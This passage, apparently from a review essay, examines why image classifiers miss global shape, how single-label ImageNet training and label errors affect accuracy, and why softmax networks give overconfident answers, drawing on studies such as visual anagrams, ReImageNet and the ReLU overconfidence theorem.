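Each explanation fit some networks. Plain convolutional networks, in which each layer passes its output only to the next, could not integrate shape globally at any stage. Networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it and add it to the output, showed a weak sensitivity to global shape in their middle layers and then lost it. Networks with recurrent connections, which feed activity back, did the same. Baker and Elder found that even brain-inspired and residual networks gave the same answers for whole and wrongly reassembled silhouettes, possibly because the networks had lost the information about global shape before they produced their answers.

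Other work that Jarvers and Neumann review supports the same conclusion. Hermann and colleagues trained decoders, small classifiers that read one property from a layer's activations, to identify the shape and the texture in cue-conflict pictures. The decoders could identify both from the late layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50. But shape became harder to identify across AlexNet's last layers and after ResNet-50 averaged over all positions, while texture remained just as easy to identify.

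A decoder can recover information that the network never uses, and it may not recover a whole shape. In a study by Islam and colleagues, decoders could often trace an object's outline from the higher convolutional layers but gave different labels to different parts of the same object. The network had evidently separated the object from its background without representing it as one thing.

Similarity tests can also mislead. In a triplet test, a researcher compares one picture with two others, such as one with the same shape and one with the same texture, and checks which is closer to it in the network's activations. Networks often look shape-biased by this measure, but Tartaglini and colleagues found that a ResNet with random weights did too, partly because two pictures with the same object in the same place share many pixels.

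### Two animals from the same pieces

The paired pictures, or anagrams, in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* avoid several of these problems. Both pictures in a pair are made of the same 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

Fenil Doshi and three colleagues at Harvard made the pairs with an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At every step, the generator estimated what to remove to make the picture look more like a wolf, and what to remove to make the shuffled version look more like an elephant. The program undid the shuffle on the second estimate and combined it with the first. After many steps, the same pieces formed a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. The set has 72 pairs drawn from nine kinds of animal, all in the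 style of a black painting on grey.

The Configural Shape Score (CSS) is the share of pairs in which a model names both animals correctly. A model that ignored arrangement could be right on half of the pictures and still score zero. Guessing independently among nine animals for each picture would solve one pair in 81, or about 1.2%.

| Model | What it learned from | ImageNet accuracy | Pairs solved, of 72 | CSS |
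| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 75.0% | 56 | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 84.1% | 44 | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Images with class labels | 76.4% | 17 | 23.6% |
| BagNet-33 | Images with class labels | 61.3% | 4 | 5.5% |

The team tested 86 models. The best were all vision transformers trained with captions or without labels, and they did nearly as well as people who saw each picture for three-quarters of a second. ResNet-50 solved 12 anagram pairs. A model might in theory solve anagrams by using the seams where pieces meet, since these differ between the two arrangements. BagNet, a modified ResNet restricted to small patches, served as a control for this. It solved almost none of the pairs, even though its patches can straddle the seams.

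SigLIP and the ordinary ViT in the table have the same basic design and almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but SigLIP solved more than three times as many pairs, so the difference must lie largely in the training. This shows that an architecture able to connect distant parts of a picture may hardly use that ability after training on class labels. It doesn't refute Kayyam's argument that purely feed-forward convolutional networks need replacing, since every top scorer was a transformer.

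It is less clear which aspect of the training made the difference. Doshi and his co-authors credit objectives that reward a consistent description of the whole image. But the anagrams are paintings, and captioned web images include many paintings, whereas ImageNet-1k consists of photographs. Some of the ordinary ViT's failures may therefore be failures to recognise a painted wolf in any arrangement. A large amount of data does not seem to be enough by itself, because the team also tested convolutional networks trained on around a billion images, and none of them was among the best performers.

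### What the successful models do differently

In a vision transformer, patches of the picture exchange information only through a step called attention, so an experimenter can block some of these exchanges and see what the model can no longer do. DINOv2 divides a picture into 256 patches. The researchers restricted attention in selected layers so that each patch could receive information only from patches within one or two steps of it, or only from patches further away.

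DINOv2's score collapsed when patches in the middle layers could draw only on nearby patches, but hardly changed when they could draw only on distant ones. Restrictions in the early and late layers mattered much less. The researchers conclude that, about halfway through its layers, the model uses distant parts of an image to interpret each part. Restricting the ordinary ViT to nearby patches affected it less, so it evidently relied less on distant ones.

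The two restrictions differ greatly in size, though. At most 13 of the 256 patches lie within two steps of any patch, counting the patch itself, so "neighbours only" removes at least 243 sources of information and "distant only" removes at most 13. The experiment shows that DINOv2 needs information from beyond each patch's nearest neighbours and can work without them. A fairer test of the effect of distance would keep 13 patches chosen at random from the whole picture.

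A second analysis, which works for any kind of network, compared activations for 60 pairs of pictures that showed different animals made from the same pieces, 60 that showed the same animal made from different pieces, and 60 that shared neither. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a caption-trained model that also solved 56 anagrams, activations were most similar for pictures with the same pieces. Beyond the middle layers, they became more similar for pictures of the same animal, and by the end sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, shared pieces had the most effect on similarity in every layer.

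ResNet-50 therefore seems to have little usable information at any depth about how the pieces of an anagram are arranged. This is compatible with Jarvers and Neumann's finding that the middle layers of residual networks are weakly sensitive to arrangement, because identical pieces make the images strongly similar, which could easily hide a weak signal. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) partly explain the mechanism in *When Models See Wholes*. Models with high scores preserve precise information about each patch's position into their deeper layers, while attention adds to the description of what the patch contains.

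Doshi and his co-authors think that shape bias and the anagram score measure different things. Shape bias also rises with adversarial training, which uses photographs altered to fool the network, and with pruning, which turns off all but the most active units in each layer. Neither technique raised the anagram score much. Removing the conflicting texture from the background of cue-conflict pictures raised shape bias about as much as stylised training did, even though the network was unchanged. Across the 86 models, the correlation between the two scores was 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

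Compared with shape bias, the anagram score also better predicted other abilities, such as recognising noisy pictures (a correlation of 0.81, against 0.62) and relying on the object instead of its background (0.76 against 0.32). Many of the 86 models are variants of a few families, so these correlations rest on fewer than 86 independent cases. They also don't show that sensitivity to arrangement causes the better performance on these other tests.

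### Does a match with the brain mean a shared way of seeing?

Activations in these networks predict activity in the human visual system quite well. *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures* (2024) attributes this to texture, whereas many researchers have taken it as a sign that networks and people recognise objects in a similar way. Loke, Soerensen and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people who viewed ordinary pictures, cut-out objects and scrambled versions that kept the texture but contained no recognisable object, then tried to predict the recordings from the activations of five kinds of network.

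When people viewed the ordinary pictures, the network's activations for those pictures predicted the brain recordings only slightly better than its activations for the scrambled versions did. A network can therefore match this kind of brain signal without representing the object. The match was closest when people viewed the textures.

The study has limits as evidence about human vision. Each picture appeared for a tenth of a second, people had no task, and scalp recordings blur the activity of large brain areas. The researchers also made the textures with VGG-19, so the scrambled pictures kept the kind of statistics that such networks compute. A preprint from August, *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026), argues for a similar conclusion. It starts from the observation that improving networks' object recognition doesn't reliably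 improve their predictions of brain responses.

However, networks have probably learned more than texture. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions of activation in networks with varied designs and tasks. Some dimensions recurred across the networks, and visualisations suggest that these encode both simple image statistics and properties related to meaning.

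### Does the network lack the human concept?

A network might label most photographs of birds correctly but miss silhouettes, sketches and rearranged figures. It may have the concept of a bird and sometimes misapply it, or it may have learned a different category that happens to coincide with birds in photographs. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, discusses this question for adversarial perturbations, the tiny calculated changes that fool a particular network. The post raises the concern that the network has really learned a "squiggly alien set" of pictures, which contains many obvious non-birds and leaves out many obvious birds.

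A classifier can be highly accurate and still learn the wrong boundary between categories. The post describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues in which a network had to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. After training on a million examples, it made no errors in ten million trials. Yet the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid that cut through one sphere or the other along most of its axes, so some points on the spheres had to be misclassified.

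Ilyas and colleagues argued that fine patterns people don't notice can be good evidence of what a photograph shows, so a network gains accuracy by using them. To support this, they trained a network only on pictures that carried the fine patterns of a different class from the one people would see, and labelled each picture with that different class. The network still did well on ordinary photographs. On this view, the patterns a network uses to identify birds are real features of bird photographs, though they aren't what people mean by "bird".

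According to the post, better training may bring networks' categories closer to people's. Its main evidence comes from Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, who gave networks adversarial training and then searched for small image changes that would still alter the networks' answers. The changes they found also altered people's answers, though they were less than a quarter as large as the typical difference between two ImageNet photographs. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people. At least near ordinary photographs, these networks seem to place the boundary between dog and cat roughly where people do.

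In the comments, Wei Dai objected that adversarial training treats symptoms. He argued that networks rely too much on fine detail and answer confidently even when the detail matches one class and the overall shape matches another. Someone replied that this overreliance disappears as models grow, and the discussion turned to a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters whose shape bias was 87%, against 96% for people. A sceptical commenter asked whether the model's size had produced this result or researchers had been aiming to score well on the benchmark.

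The anagram results weaken both pieces of optimistic evidence. A network's shape bias can rise without the network becoming more sensitive to how parts are arranged, so the large transformer's 87% doesn't show that it processes whole shapes as people do. Adversarial training is one of the methods that raise shape bias without improving the anagram score. A network could therefore match people's judgements about which small changes turn a dog into a cat and still be insensitive to where the dog's legs are.

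Another commenter argued that the comparison is unfair to networks, because people make sense of strange pictures by reflecting, experimenting and talking to each other, while a classifier is raw perception without such correction. This is a reasonable point about puzzles that take a minute to solve. It explains less about silhouettes, which people named more accurately than networks after a tenth of a second, or about anagrams, where three-quarters of a second leaves little time for reflection.

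Classifiers probably differ in how they represent visual categories. VGG-16's failures on line drawings are weak evidence that it lacked concepts of the objects drawn, since replacing its later layers while keeping its earlier features fixed most of the failures. The evidence that ResNet-50 lacked such concepts is stronger, because in every layer its representations were most similar for pictures made of the same pieces, whichever animal the pieces formed.

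## Does training with one label per image cause failures?

Training on photographs left VGG-16's late layers poorly suited to drawings, even though its middle layers still carried usable information. One possible cause is the labels. ImageNet-1k gives every photograph exactly one correct class, although many photographs show several things. This could make models look worse than they are, because a model that names the second object in a photograph gets no credit. It could also make models worse, because it trains them to treat the second object as absent. These two claims need different evidence, and there is far more for the first.

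### How training treats a second object

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, write the cross-entropy loss for one photograph in a form that makes the effect easy to work out:

$$L = -\sum_k t_k z_k + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, and the target $t_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the other 999. Differentiating with respect to one logit gives

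$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - t_k$$

which is the predicted probability minus the target. Training pushes each logit in the opposite direction to this gradient, so a class with a probability above its target goes down and a class below its target goes up.

Suppose a photograph of a dog with a ball is labelled "dog", and the network gives "dog" and "ball" a probability of 0.5 each. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for "dog" and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for "ball". Training therefore pushes "dog" up and "ball" down equally hard, even though the ball is clearly visible, and the gradient reaches zero only when "dog" has all the probability.

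The network still learns to recognise balls, because other photographs have the label "ball" and training on them raises the probability of that label. Suppose that of 100 very similar pictures of dogs with balls, 70 have the label "dog" and 30 have the label "ball". If the network gives "dog" a probability of $p$, the average gradient for "dog" is $p - 0.7$, which is zero when $p = 0.7$. The network therefore learns how often each label was used for such pictures, but not that all 100 contain both objects.

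### Softmax and yes-or-no outputs

The usual alternative is to give each class its own yes-or-no output, using the sigmoid function:

$$\sigma(z_k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_k}}$$

Each output lies between 0 and 1, but the outputs don't have to sum to one. A logit of 3 gives about 0.95 whatever the other logits are. The gradient of the corresponding loss is $\sigma(z_k) - t_k$, which has the same form as before. If the photograph has both labels, the gradient is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05 for each class, so training raises both logits slightly.

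The table compares four ways to train on the same photograph, with both logits at 3.

| Output and labels | Push on "dog" | Push on "ball" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax, "dog" only | Up, 0.50 | Down, 0.50 |
| Softmax, half a label for each | None | None |
| Sigmoids, "dog" only | Up, 0.05 | Down, 0.95 |
| Sigmoids, both labels | Up, 0.05 | Up, 0.05 |

The third row shows that sigmoids don't solve the problem by themselves. With only one label, they push "ball" down almost twice as hard as softmax does. On the 100 similar photographs, they would also settle at 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "ball", because the missing label causes the problem during training with either function.

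Softmax also limits what the network can express. Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani (2024), in *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of a picture containing both a cat and a dog. A softmax classifier might give each 0.5, which looks like indecision, even though the network has found clear evidence of both animals and might have given each 0.9 without this limit.

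Scoring each category independently isn't always an advantage. *On the Structures of Representation for the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2020), which is about labelling every pixel of a picture, describes sigmoid outputs as a set of independent detectors and considers them a poor choice when exactly one category is right. A softmax accounts for the fact that a pixel can't be both road and sky.

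### Two answers for one object

A cue-conflict image, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, also has two defensible answers, but a softmax can raise the probability of one only by lowering the probability of others. If a network gives "elephant" a logit of 8 and "cat" a logit of 5, the softmax probabilities are about 0.95 and 0.05, which makes it look as if the network barely detected the cat. With the same logits, sigmoid outputs would give both classes more than 0.99.

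However, the order of the two answers is the same in both cases. Softmax never changes which class has the highest logit, so applying it when the classifier gives its answer can't make the classifier mistake a cat for an elephant. It can only hide how strong the evidence for the second-place class was. Putting a softmax-trained network's logits through sigmoids doesn't recover that strength, because the softmax loss depends only on the gaps between logits, not on their overall level.

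Competition between two reasonable answers also doesn't explain some of the worst results. ResNet-50 ranked a lemur and a black swan above every domestic cat for the elephant-skinned cat. VGG-19's first answer matched neither the shape nor the texture for most of Baker's texture-filled silhouettes.

### How many photographs show only one thing?

ImageNet's makers found their photographs by searching for each class name, so a label records what somebody searched for, which may not be the most prominent thing in the photograph. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, set out to relabel the 50,000 photographs that researchers use to test models. They found three kinds of fault:

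- Some photographs show several objects, such as a desk with a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse.
- Some labels seemed right only because the annotators didn't see the alternatives, as when a school bus had the label "passenger car".
- Some pairs of classes are practically the same, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses" or "laptop" and "notebook".

A single-label classifier cannot overcome the last fault. If a picture of a portable computer is equally likely to have either of two labels, the best possible network gives each label a probability of 0.5 and is wrong half the time.

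The team used six models to suggest labels, and kept the original label without human review where all six agreed with it. Annotators reviewed the other 24,889 photographs in tasks of up to eight suggested labels, with five annotators per task. The resulting dataset, known as ReaL, has 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs and none for the remaining 3,163. This method probably undercounts second objects, because nobody looked for them in the photographs on which the models agreed.

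Later studies found more. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 625 of the classes for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, leaving out most wildlife because identifying it takes expert knowledge. The same group then covered all 1,000 classes in ReImageNet, a set described in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026).

| Relabelling | Photographs | Several valid labels | No valid class |
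| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReaL, 2020 | 50,000 | 14.9% | Not comparable |
| 625 classes, 2026 | 31,250 | 37.9% | 4.3% |
| ReImageNet, 2026 | 50,000 | 33.3% | 3.8% |

ReImageNet's team judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong, including those on photographs with no valid class.

The share of photographs that need more than one label depends on which objects annotators are told to mark. ReImageNet's annotators first tried to mark every visible object, but kept finding objects a few dozen pixels wide that they could recognise only from context, so the team changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out at first sight. Across these counts, between one in seven and two in five photographs need more than one label.

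All three projects relabelled test photographs, but networks learn from the 1.28 million training photographs. Volkov and colleagues make no claim about the training set and cite evidence that it differs from the test set. The training set very likely has the same kinds of faults, but these figures don't measure how often they occur.

### Do single labels make models look worse?

One remedy is to count an answer as correct if it matches any valid label. Kisel and colleagues scored the same models against the original labels and against their own new ones. The table gives some of the results.

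| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaliGemma 2 | Language model that accepts images | 37.1% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | Language model that accepts images | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | Image-text matching model | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| EfficientNetV2 | Classifier trained on class labels | 85.3% | 86.5% |
| EVA-02 | Classifier trained on class labels | 90.1% | 90.0% |

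The gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 fell from 13.7 points to 7.7 with the new labels. A small part of this drop comes from counting every answer as correct when a photograph had no valid class. Without those photographs, the gap is still only about 8 points.

EVA-02 gained nothing because it had already adapted to the original labels, including their mistakes. Annotators found 1,894 photographs with only one valid label, which differed from the original. GPT-4o was right on 38% of these and EVA-02 on 27%, although EVA-02 was much more accurate overall. The original labels therefore understate the accuracy of models that didn't learn from them and overstate the accuracy of some that did.

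Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, applied the same idea to ImageNetV2, a newer test set on which models do worse even though its makers closely copied ImageNet's original procedure. Across 315 models, accuracy was roughly 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. When any valid label counted as correct, the drop was between 0 and 11 points, and for 78 models it was under one point. The researchers attribute much of the original drop to photographs containing more than one object, since they found several valid labels for about 48% of ImageNetV2's photographs but only 16% of ImageNet's.

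That comparison may be unreliable. The 16% comes from ReaL, which probably missed many second objects, while the 48% comes from a separate relabelling by some of the same researchers. If the ImageNetV2 annotators accepted more labels, models would gain more on ImageNetV2 for that reason alone. An earlier study that Anzaku and colleagues cite had people label 1,000 photographs from each set and found much closer rates of 30.0% and 34.4%. ReImageNet's 33.3% for the original set also suggests that 16% is too low.

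Anzaku and colleagues also tested whether models find all of an image's labels, by taking as many of a model's top answers as the image has valid labels. Scores were 0 to 6 points lower on ImageNetV2. The formula they print counts agreement over all thousand classes, which would give even a very bad model over 95%. They report much lower scores, so they must have calculated them differently. These results don't fully support their conclusion that models do equally well or better on ImageNetV2, because most models still scored lower on it.

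### Do wrong labels explain the low scores on drawings?

Test sets built on ImageNet's classes, including sets of drawings, also contain label errors. To estimate how many labels are wrong, Volkov and colleagues took pictures for which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, gave the same answer. That answer was wrong 4.7% of the time on ImageNet photographs with corrected labels, and disagreed with the label 13.4% of the time on ImageNet-Sketch. They attribute the difference to bad labels, and estimate that at least 2,861 of the 50,889 sketches have one. The same method gives 456 of the 30,000 renditions in ImageNet-R.

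They call these numbers lower bounds, but that assumes the two models are no more likely to share a mistake on a sketch than on a photograph. This is doubtful, since networks with different designs have mistaken all sorts of sketches for hooks and corkscrews. So some of the 2,861 cases may be correctly labelled sketches that both models got wrong.

Even if the estimate is accurate, it covers only 5.6% of the sketches. ResNet-50 classified 22.9% of ImageNet-Sketch correctly with a single crop. If all of those labels were wrong and correcting each one turned an error into a correct answer, its accuracy would rise to about 28.5%, still far below its 76% on ordinary photographs.

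ReImageNet gives a more direct test, because its annotators marked objects that appear as toys, drawings or other artificial versions. It has 410 such photographs with a single valid label. EfficientNetV2 classified 79.0% of these correctly, compared with 88.8% of all single-label photographs. DINOv3, a model from the same family as DINOv2, scored 81.7% and 89.0%. Each score on the 410 photographs is uncertain by about four points because there are so few of them. Still, all ten models did worse on them, even though the labels had been corrected and each photograph had only one valid answer.

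Volkov and colleagues suggest that training with language helps, since GPT-5.4's score fell by only 2.3 points. But it started from a lower score, and its 75.6% on these pictures was below EfficientNetV2's 79.0%. EVA-02, which finished its training on class labels, scored highest at 87.3%.

Borji (2023) reports similar results in *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)*, using a set of 8,060 photographs, drawings and computer-generated pictures. Most of the pictures show one main object, and three annotators agreed with every label. Ten models trained on ImageNet still averaged about 30% accuracy on the classes they shared with the set. Borji noticed that they often failed on drawings, on unusual objects and on pictures where more than one object could be the main one.

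He also cropped 393 photographs from ImageNet-A, a set of images chosen because ResNet-50 failed on them, so that little besides the target object remained. Accuracy rose in every category even though the crops were blurry. This suggests that other objects account for some of the failures in cluttered photographs. They can't explain failures on a black silhouette on a white page, because it contains no other objects.

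### Which mistakes remain?

To separate real errors from faults in the labels, experts reviewed by hand the 676 supposed mistakes of ViT-3B, a very accurate vision transformer. They decided that 298 of them (44%) were correct answers, ambiguous cases or problems with the original label.

In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2023) built a program to do this kind of sorting and ran it on 962 models. The program first accepts answers that overlap with the label in meaning, such as "tusker" for an African elephant, then answers that name another object in the photograph, such as "barn" for an ox standing in front of one. Missing labels alone explained up to 60% of a model's errors. The share was larger for more accurate models because they make fewer real mistakes.

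The program then sorts the remaining errors into types. For ViT-3B's 378 remaining mistakes, it gave these results:

| Type of mistake | Example from the paper | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confusion between very similar classes | A French horn called a cornet | 224 | 59% |
| Object not on the class list, answer close to it | A butterflyfish called a rock beauty | 49 | 13% |
| Untypical example of its class | An odd whistle called perfume | 12 | 3% |
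| Answer often seen alongside the real object | A ski mask called a ski | 31 | 8% |
| None of these | | 62 | 16% |

The program always chooses the mildest explanation that fits, so the figures in the first rows may be too high. It agreed with the experts on 73% of the mistakes it could explain.

Untypical examples, the type closest to a drawing or a cut-out, make up only 3% of the mistakes. That low figure is weak evidence of how well ViT-3B would recognise silhouettes, because ImageNet's test photographs include few of them. The program also identifies untypical pictures only from a list that the experts compiled while reviewing ViT-3B and one other top model. The list leaves out any picture that both models got right, even if an older network gets it wrong.

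### Do single labels make models worse?

The best evidence that single labels affect what networks learn comes from photographs with several correct labels. Beyer and colleagues calculated how often a model would match the original label if it recognised everything and then picked one of the valid labels at random. For "desktop computer" it would match 29.9% of the time, because most of these photographs also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. VGG-16 matched 60.0% of the time and Noisy Student 71.1%. The networks had evidently learned which of several visible objects was likely to be the label, perhaps from how the photographs were framed.

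When each image has only one label, a network has to learn to guess which object the label names. This detracts from learning to recognise objects, but it doesn't stop the network from recognising the other objects in the image. To test this, Anzaku and colleagues built PatchML by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and placing two, three, four, six or nine of them on a black background, so that no familiar scene could help. They then checked whether networks ranked the right classes highest. The best model, whose final training used one label per photograph, scored 74.5%, and in some pictures its nine highest-ranked answers were exactly the nine objects.

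Training still seemed to matter. A vision transformer called VOLO came third on PatchML, although 55 of the 315 models were more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. During VOLO's training, a second network labelled different patches of each photograph separately. The other models in the top ten had also learned from something besides one label per image, such as features from CLIP or the outputs of another network. This fits the idea that richer labels help, but the models also differ in design, size and training data, so the ranking can't show which difference was responsible.

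Controlled experiments have mostly changed the loss rather than the labels. Kornblith and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on the original single labels, eight times with each of nine losses. Replacing softmax with sigmoid outputs raised accuracy from 77.0% to 77.9%. In almost all cases, the alternatives to plain softmax also did better on a group of harder test sets that included ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R.

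Removing the competition between classes can't be the general reason for the gains on drawings, because six of the eight alternatives still use a softmax, which makes the classes compete. These six add some other restraint, such as a penalty on large logits. One of them, which compares only the directions of the lists of numbers that represent the picture and the classes, also reached 77.9%.

The new losses also didn't produce better features overall. When the researchers froze the networks and trained a simple classifier on their last features to recognise car models, the score was 60.3% after softmax training and 56.1% after sigmoid training. Most of the network was much the same whatever the loss, and only the last third differed consistently. If the earlier layers never form information about global shape, as seems likely for ResNet-50, changing the loss probably won't make them do so.

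Changing the labels is a better test of the claim. Beyer and colleagues also tried cleaning up the training labels and, separately, switching to a sigmoid loss. Each change raised accuracy on both the original and the new test labels, but the test images were ordinary photographs. Other methods give an image more than one label. As Peychev and colleagues explain, ReLabel labels each region of a photograph separately by applying a trained network's last layer to each region before averaging over the regions. Anzaku and colleagues describe a method that infers more labels from the single one supplied. Neither account mentions a test on drawings or silhouettes.

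None of these experiments isolates the effect of extra labels on human-designed stimuli. There are also reasons to expect a limited effect. A silhouette of a bear shows one object and has one correct label, so a network that calls it a warplane isn't choosing between two valid labels. Extra labels would teach a network that a photograph can contain both a dog and a ball. They might not teach it to recognise a dog from its outline, since it could still rely on the fur in every training photograph of a dog.

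Cue-conflict images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, are a more promising case because they have two defensible answers. A clean test would train two copies of one network with sigmoid outputs on the same photographs, one with a single label per photograph and the other with every valid label. If single labels are part of the problem, the second copy should more often predict both "cat" and "elephant" for that image, without also predicting an unrelated label such as "black swan".

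## Why are classifiers confident when they are wrong?

A wrong label does less harm when the classifier's confidence is low, because a user can check the picture or ignore the label. ResNet-50's confidence gave little warning of its mistake when it labelled the elephant-skinned cat an Indian elephant. Unjustified confidence can come from the softmax formula, the training loss, or how a network behaves on inputs far from its training data.

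### Low scores can still give a confident answer

Suppose a classifier has only two classes, cat and dog, and gives a picture the logits 2 and 1. The probability of "cat" is

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} \approx 0.73$$

Softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.73 when the logits are 2 for cat and 1 for dog. It gives the same probability when they are −8 and −9, because it depends only on the gap between them. Separate yes-or-no outputs would give 0.88 for cat and 0.73 for dog in the first case, but less than 0.001 for each in the second, which amounts to "neither". With logits of −3 and −10, softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.999, although both logits are low.

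Even before softmax is applied, the logits may not show that a picture is unfamiliar. The training loss, like softmax, depends only on the differences between logits, so the network has no particular reason to give low logits to a picture unlike any in its training data.

High confidence is harder to reach when there are more classes. With two classes, a gap of 5 between the scores gives 99% confidence. With 1,000 classes, a top score that is 5 above each of the others gives only about 13%, and reaching 99% requires a gap of about 11.5 over all of them. An ImageNet-1k classifier therefore needs large gaps to give near-certain answers, and training encourages these gaps.

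### Training rewards larger logits

If a two-class network gives "cat" a logit of 2 and the other class a logit of 1, the probability of "cat" is 0.73. Multiplying both logits by five raises it to 0.99. Accuracy doesn't change, because the classes stay in the same order, but if the correct label is "cat", the cross-entropy loss falls from 0.313 to 0.007. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by enlarging the logits even after the network classifies every training image correctly. The size of the gradient on the correct logit shrinks from 0.27 to 0.007 but never reaches zero.

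This growth also affects pictures that the network gets wrong. If a sketch of a horse has a logit of 2 for "hook" and 1 for "horse", the same multiplication makes the network 99% confident in "hook". In practice, growth stops when training ends or when a penalty on large weights balances the gain from further growth. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) describes an idealised trained classifier in which the average features of each class are as large as such penalties allow.

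Label smoothing is one way to remove the incentive. It takes a little of the target from the labelled class and spreads it over all classes. At a strength of 0.1 with 1,000 classes, the labelled class has a target of 0.9001 and every other class 0.0001. The loss is then lowest at a gap of about 9.1, and larger gaps raise it.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) combined label smoothing with a second penalty on confident outputs. On two sets of photographs showing unfamiliar subgroups of familiar categories, this halved the average gap between confidence and accuracy, compared with plain cross-entropy. Accuracy was similar across the losses tested, so the result is good evidence that the training loss contributes to misplaced confidence.

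Lower confidence isn't necessarily more informative. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet-1k, with and without label smoothing, and then rejected each model's least confident answers. Smoothing made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. With errors limited to 1% of accepted answers, the smoothed models could accept almost no answers.

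Their explanation is that smoothing pushes the top logit down hardest where the answer is most likely to be right. If the top class is always right for some kind of picture, smoothing lowers its average target from 1 to about 0.9, but if it is right half the time, the target falls only from 0.5 to about 0.45.

### What happens far from the training data?

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) makes a stronger claim about overconfidence and proves it for a large family of networks. These networks use the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or a variant that shrinks them instead. They can include convolutional layers, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling, so the family covers VGG-19 and ResNet-50. It doesn't cover vision transformers, because attention isn't piecewise linear.

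Such a network divides the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant:

$$z_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

Here $x$ is the list of input numbers, $v_k$ is a list of slopes for class $k$ and $a_k$ is a constant. Both can differ from region to region. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical slopes in any region. Then, for almost every input $x$, there is a class $k$ whose softmax probability approaches 1 as the input is multiplied by a larger and larger number $\alpha$:

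$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

The proof follows the straight path that $\alpha x$ takes as $\alpha$ grows. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line can't leave it and come back. Since there are only finitely many regions, the path must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between classes $k$ and $j$ is

$$z_k(\alpha x) - z_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

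As $\alpha$ increases, the gap between the score of the class with the largest slope $v_k \cdot x$ and every other score grows, so that class's probability approaches 1. This happens in almost every direction, except the rare ones in which two classes tie for the largest slope.

Suppose that in the last region the gap between two classes is $0.2\alpha - 1$. At $\alpha = 10$ the gap is 1 and the confidence is 0.73. At $\alpha = 30$ the gap is 5 and the confidence is 0.99, and at $\alpha = 50$ the confidence is 0.9999. The confidence rises even though the network has no more information about the input. Dividing every logit by a fixed number would only shift the rise to larger values of $\alpha$.

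Hein and his co-authors think normally trained networks almost always meet the condition about slopes. Training a network to violate it might have cured the overconfidence, but they know of no way to do that. An older kind of classifier scores an input by its distance from the training examples. They prove that its logits approach zero far from all the examples, so softmax gives every class nearly the same probability. Softmax alone therefore doesn't force a network to be confident about strange inputs.

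### Does this apply to a drawing?

Hein and his co-authors acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because multiplying a picture by $\alpha$ makes every pixel brighter, and a pixel can't be brighter than white. A black silhouette on a white page may be very unlike a photograph, but its pixel values lie within the normal range.

They also tested whether the limit on brightness prevents the problem. They took pictures of random noise, multiplied the values in each one until the network reached 99.9% confidence, and then cut them back to the valid range. Four ordinary networks, trained on small pictures of digits or objects, still gave answers with more than 95% confidence for 98.7% to 99.9% of these pictures. So a network can give a near-certain answer to a meaningless picture even when its values are valid. But they chose the multipliers to produce high confidence, and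 the pictures were extreme. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the median multiplier was 8.1, which pushes about 88% of the colour values to their maximum.

The results were less extreme for more typical unfamiliar pictures. The table shows the average confidence of the same four networks on their own test pictures, on other image collections and on smoothed noise without the multiplication.

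| Training pictures | Classes | Own test pictures | Other collections | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 99.1% | 49.2–82.1% | 46.3% |
| House numbers | 10 | 98.0% | 72.2–73.2% | 72.0% |
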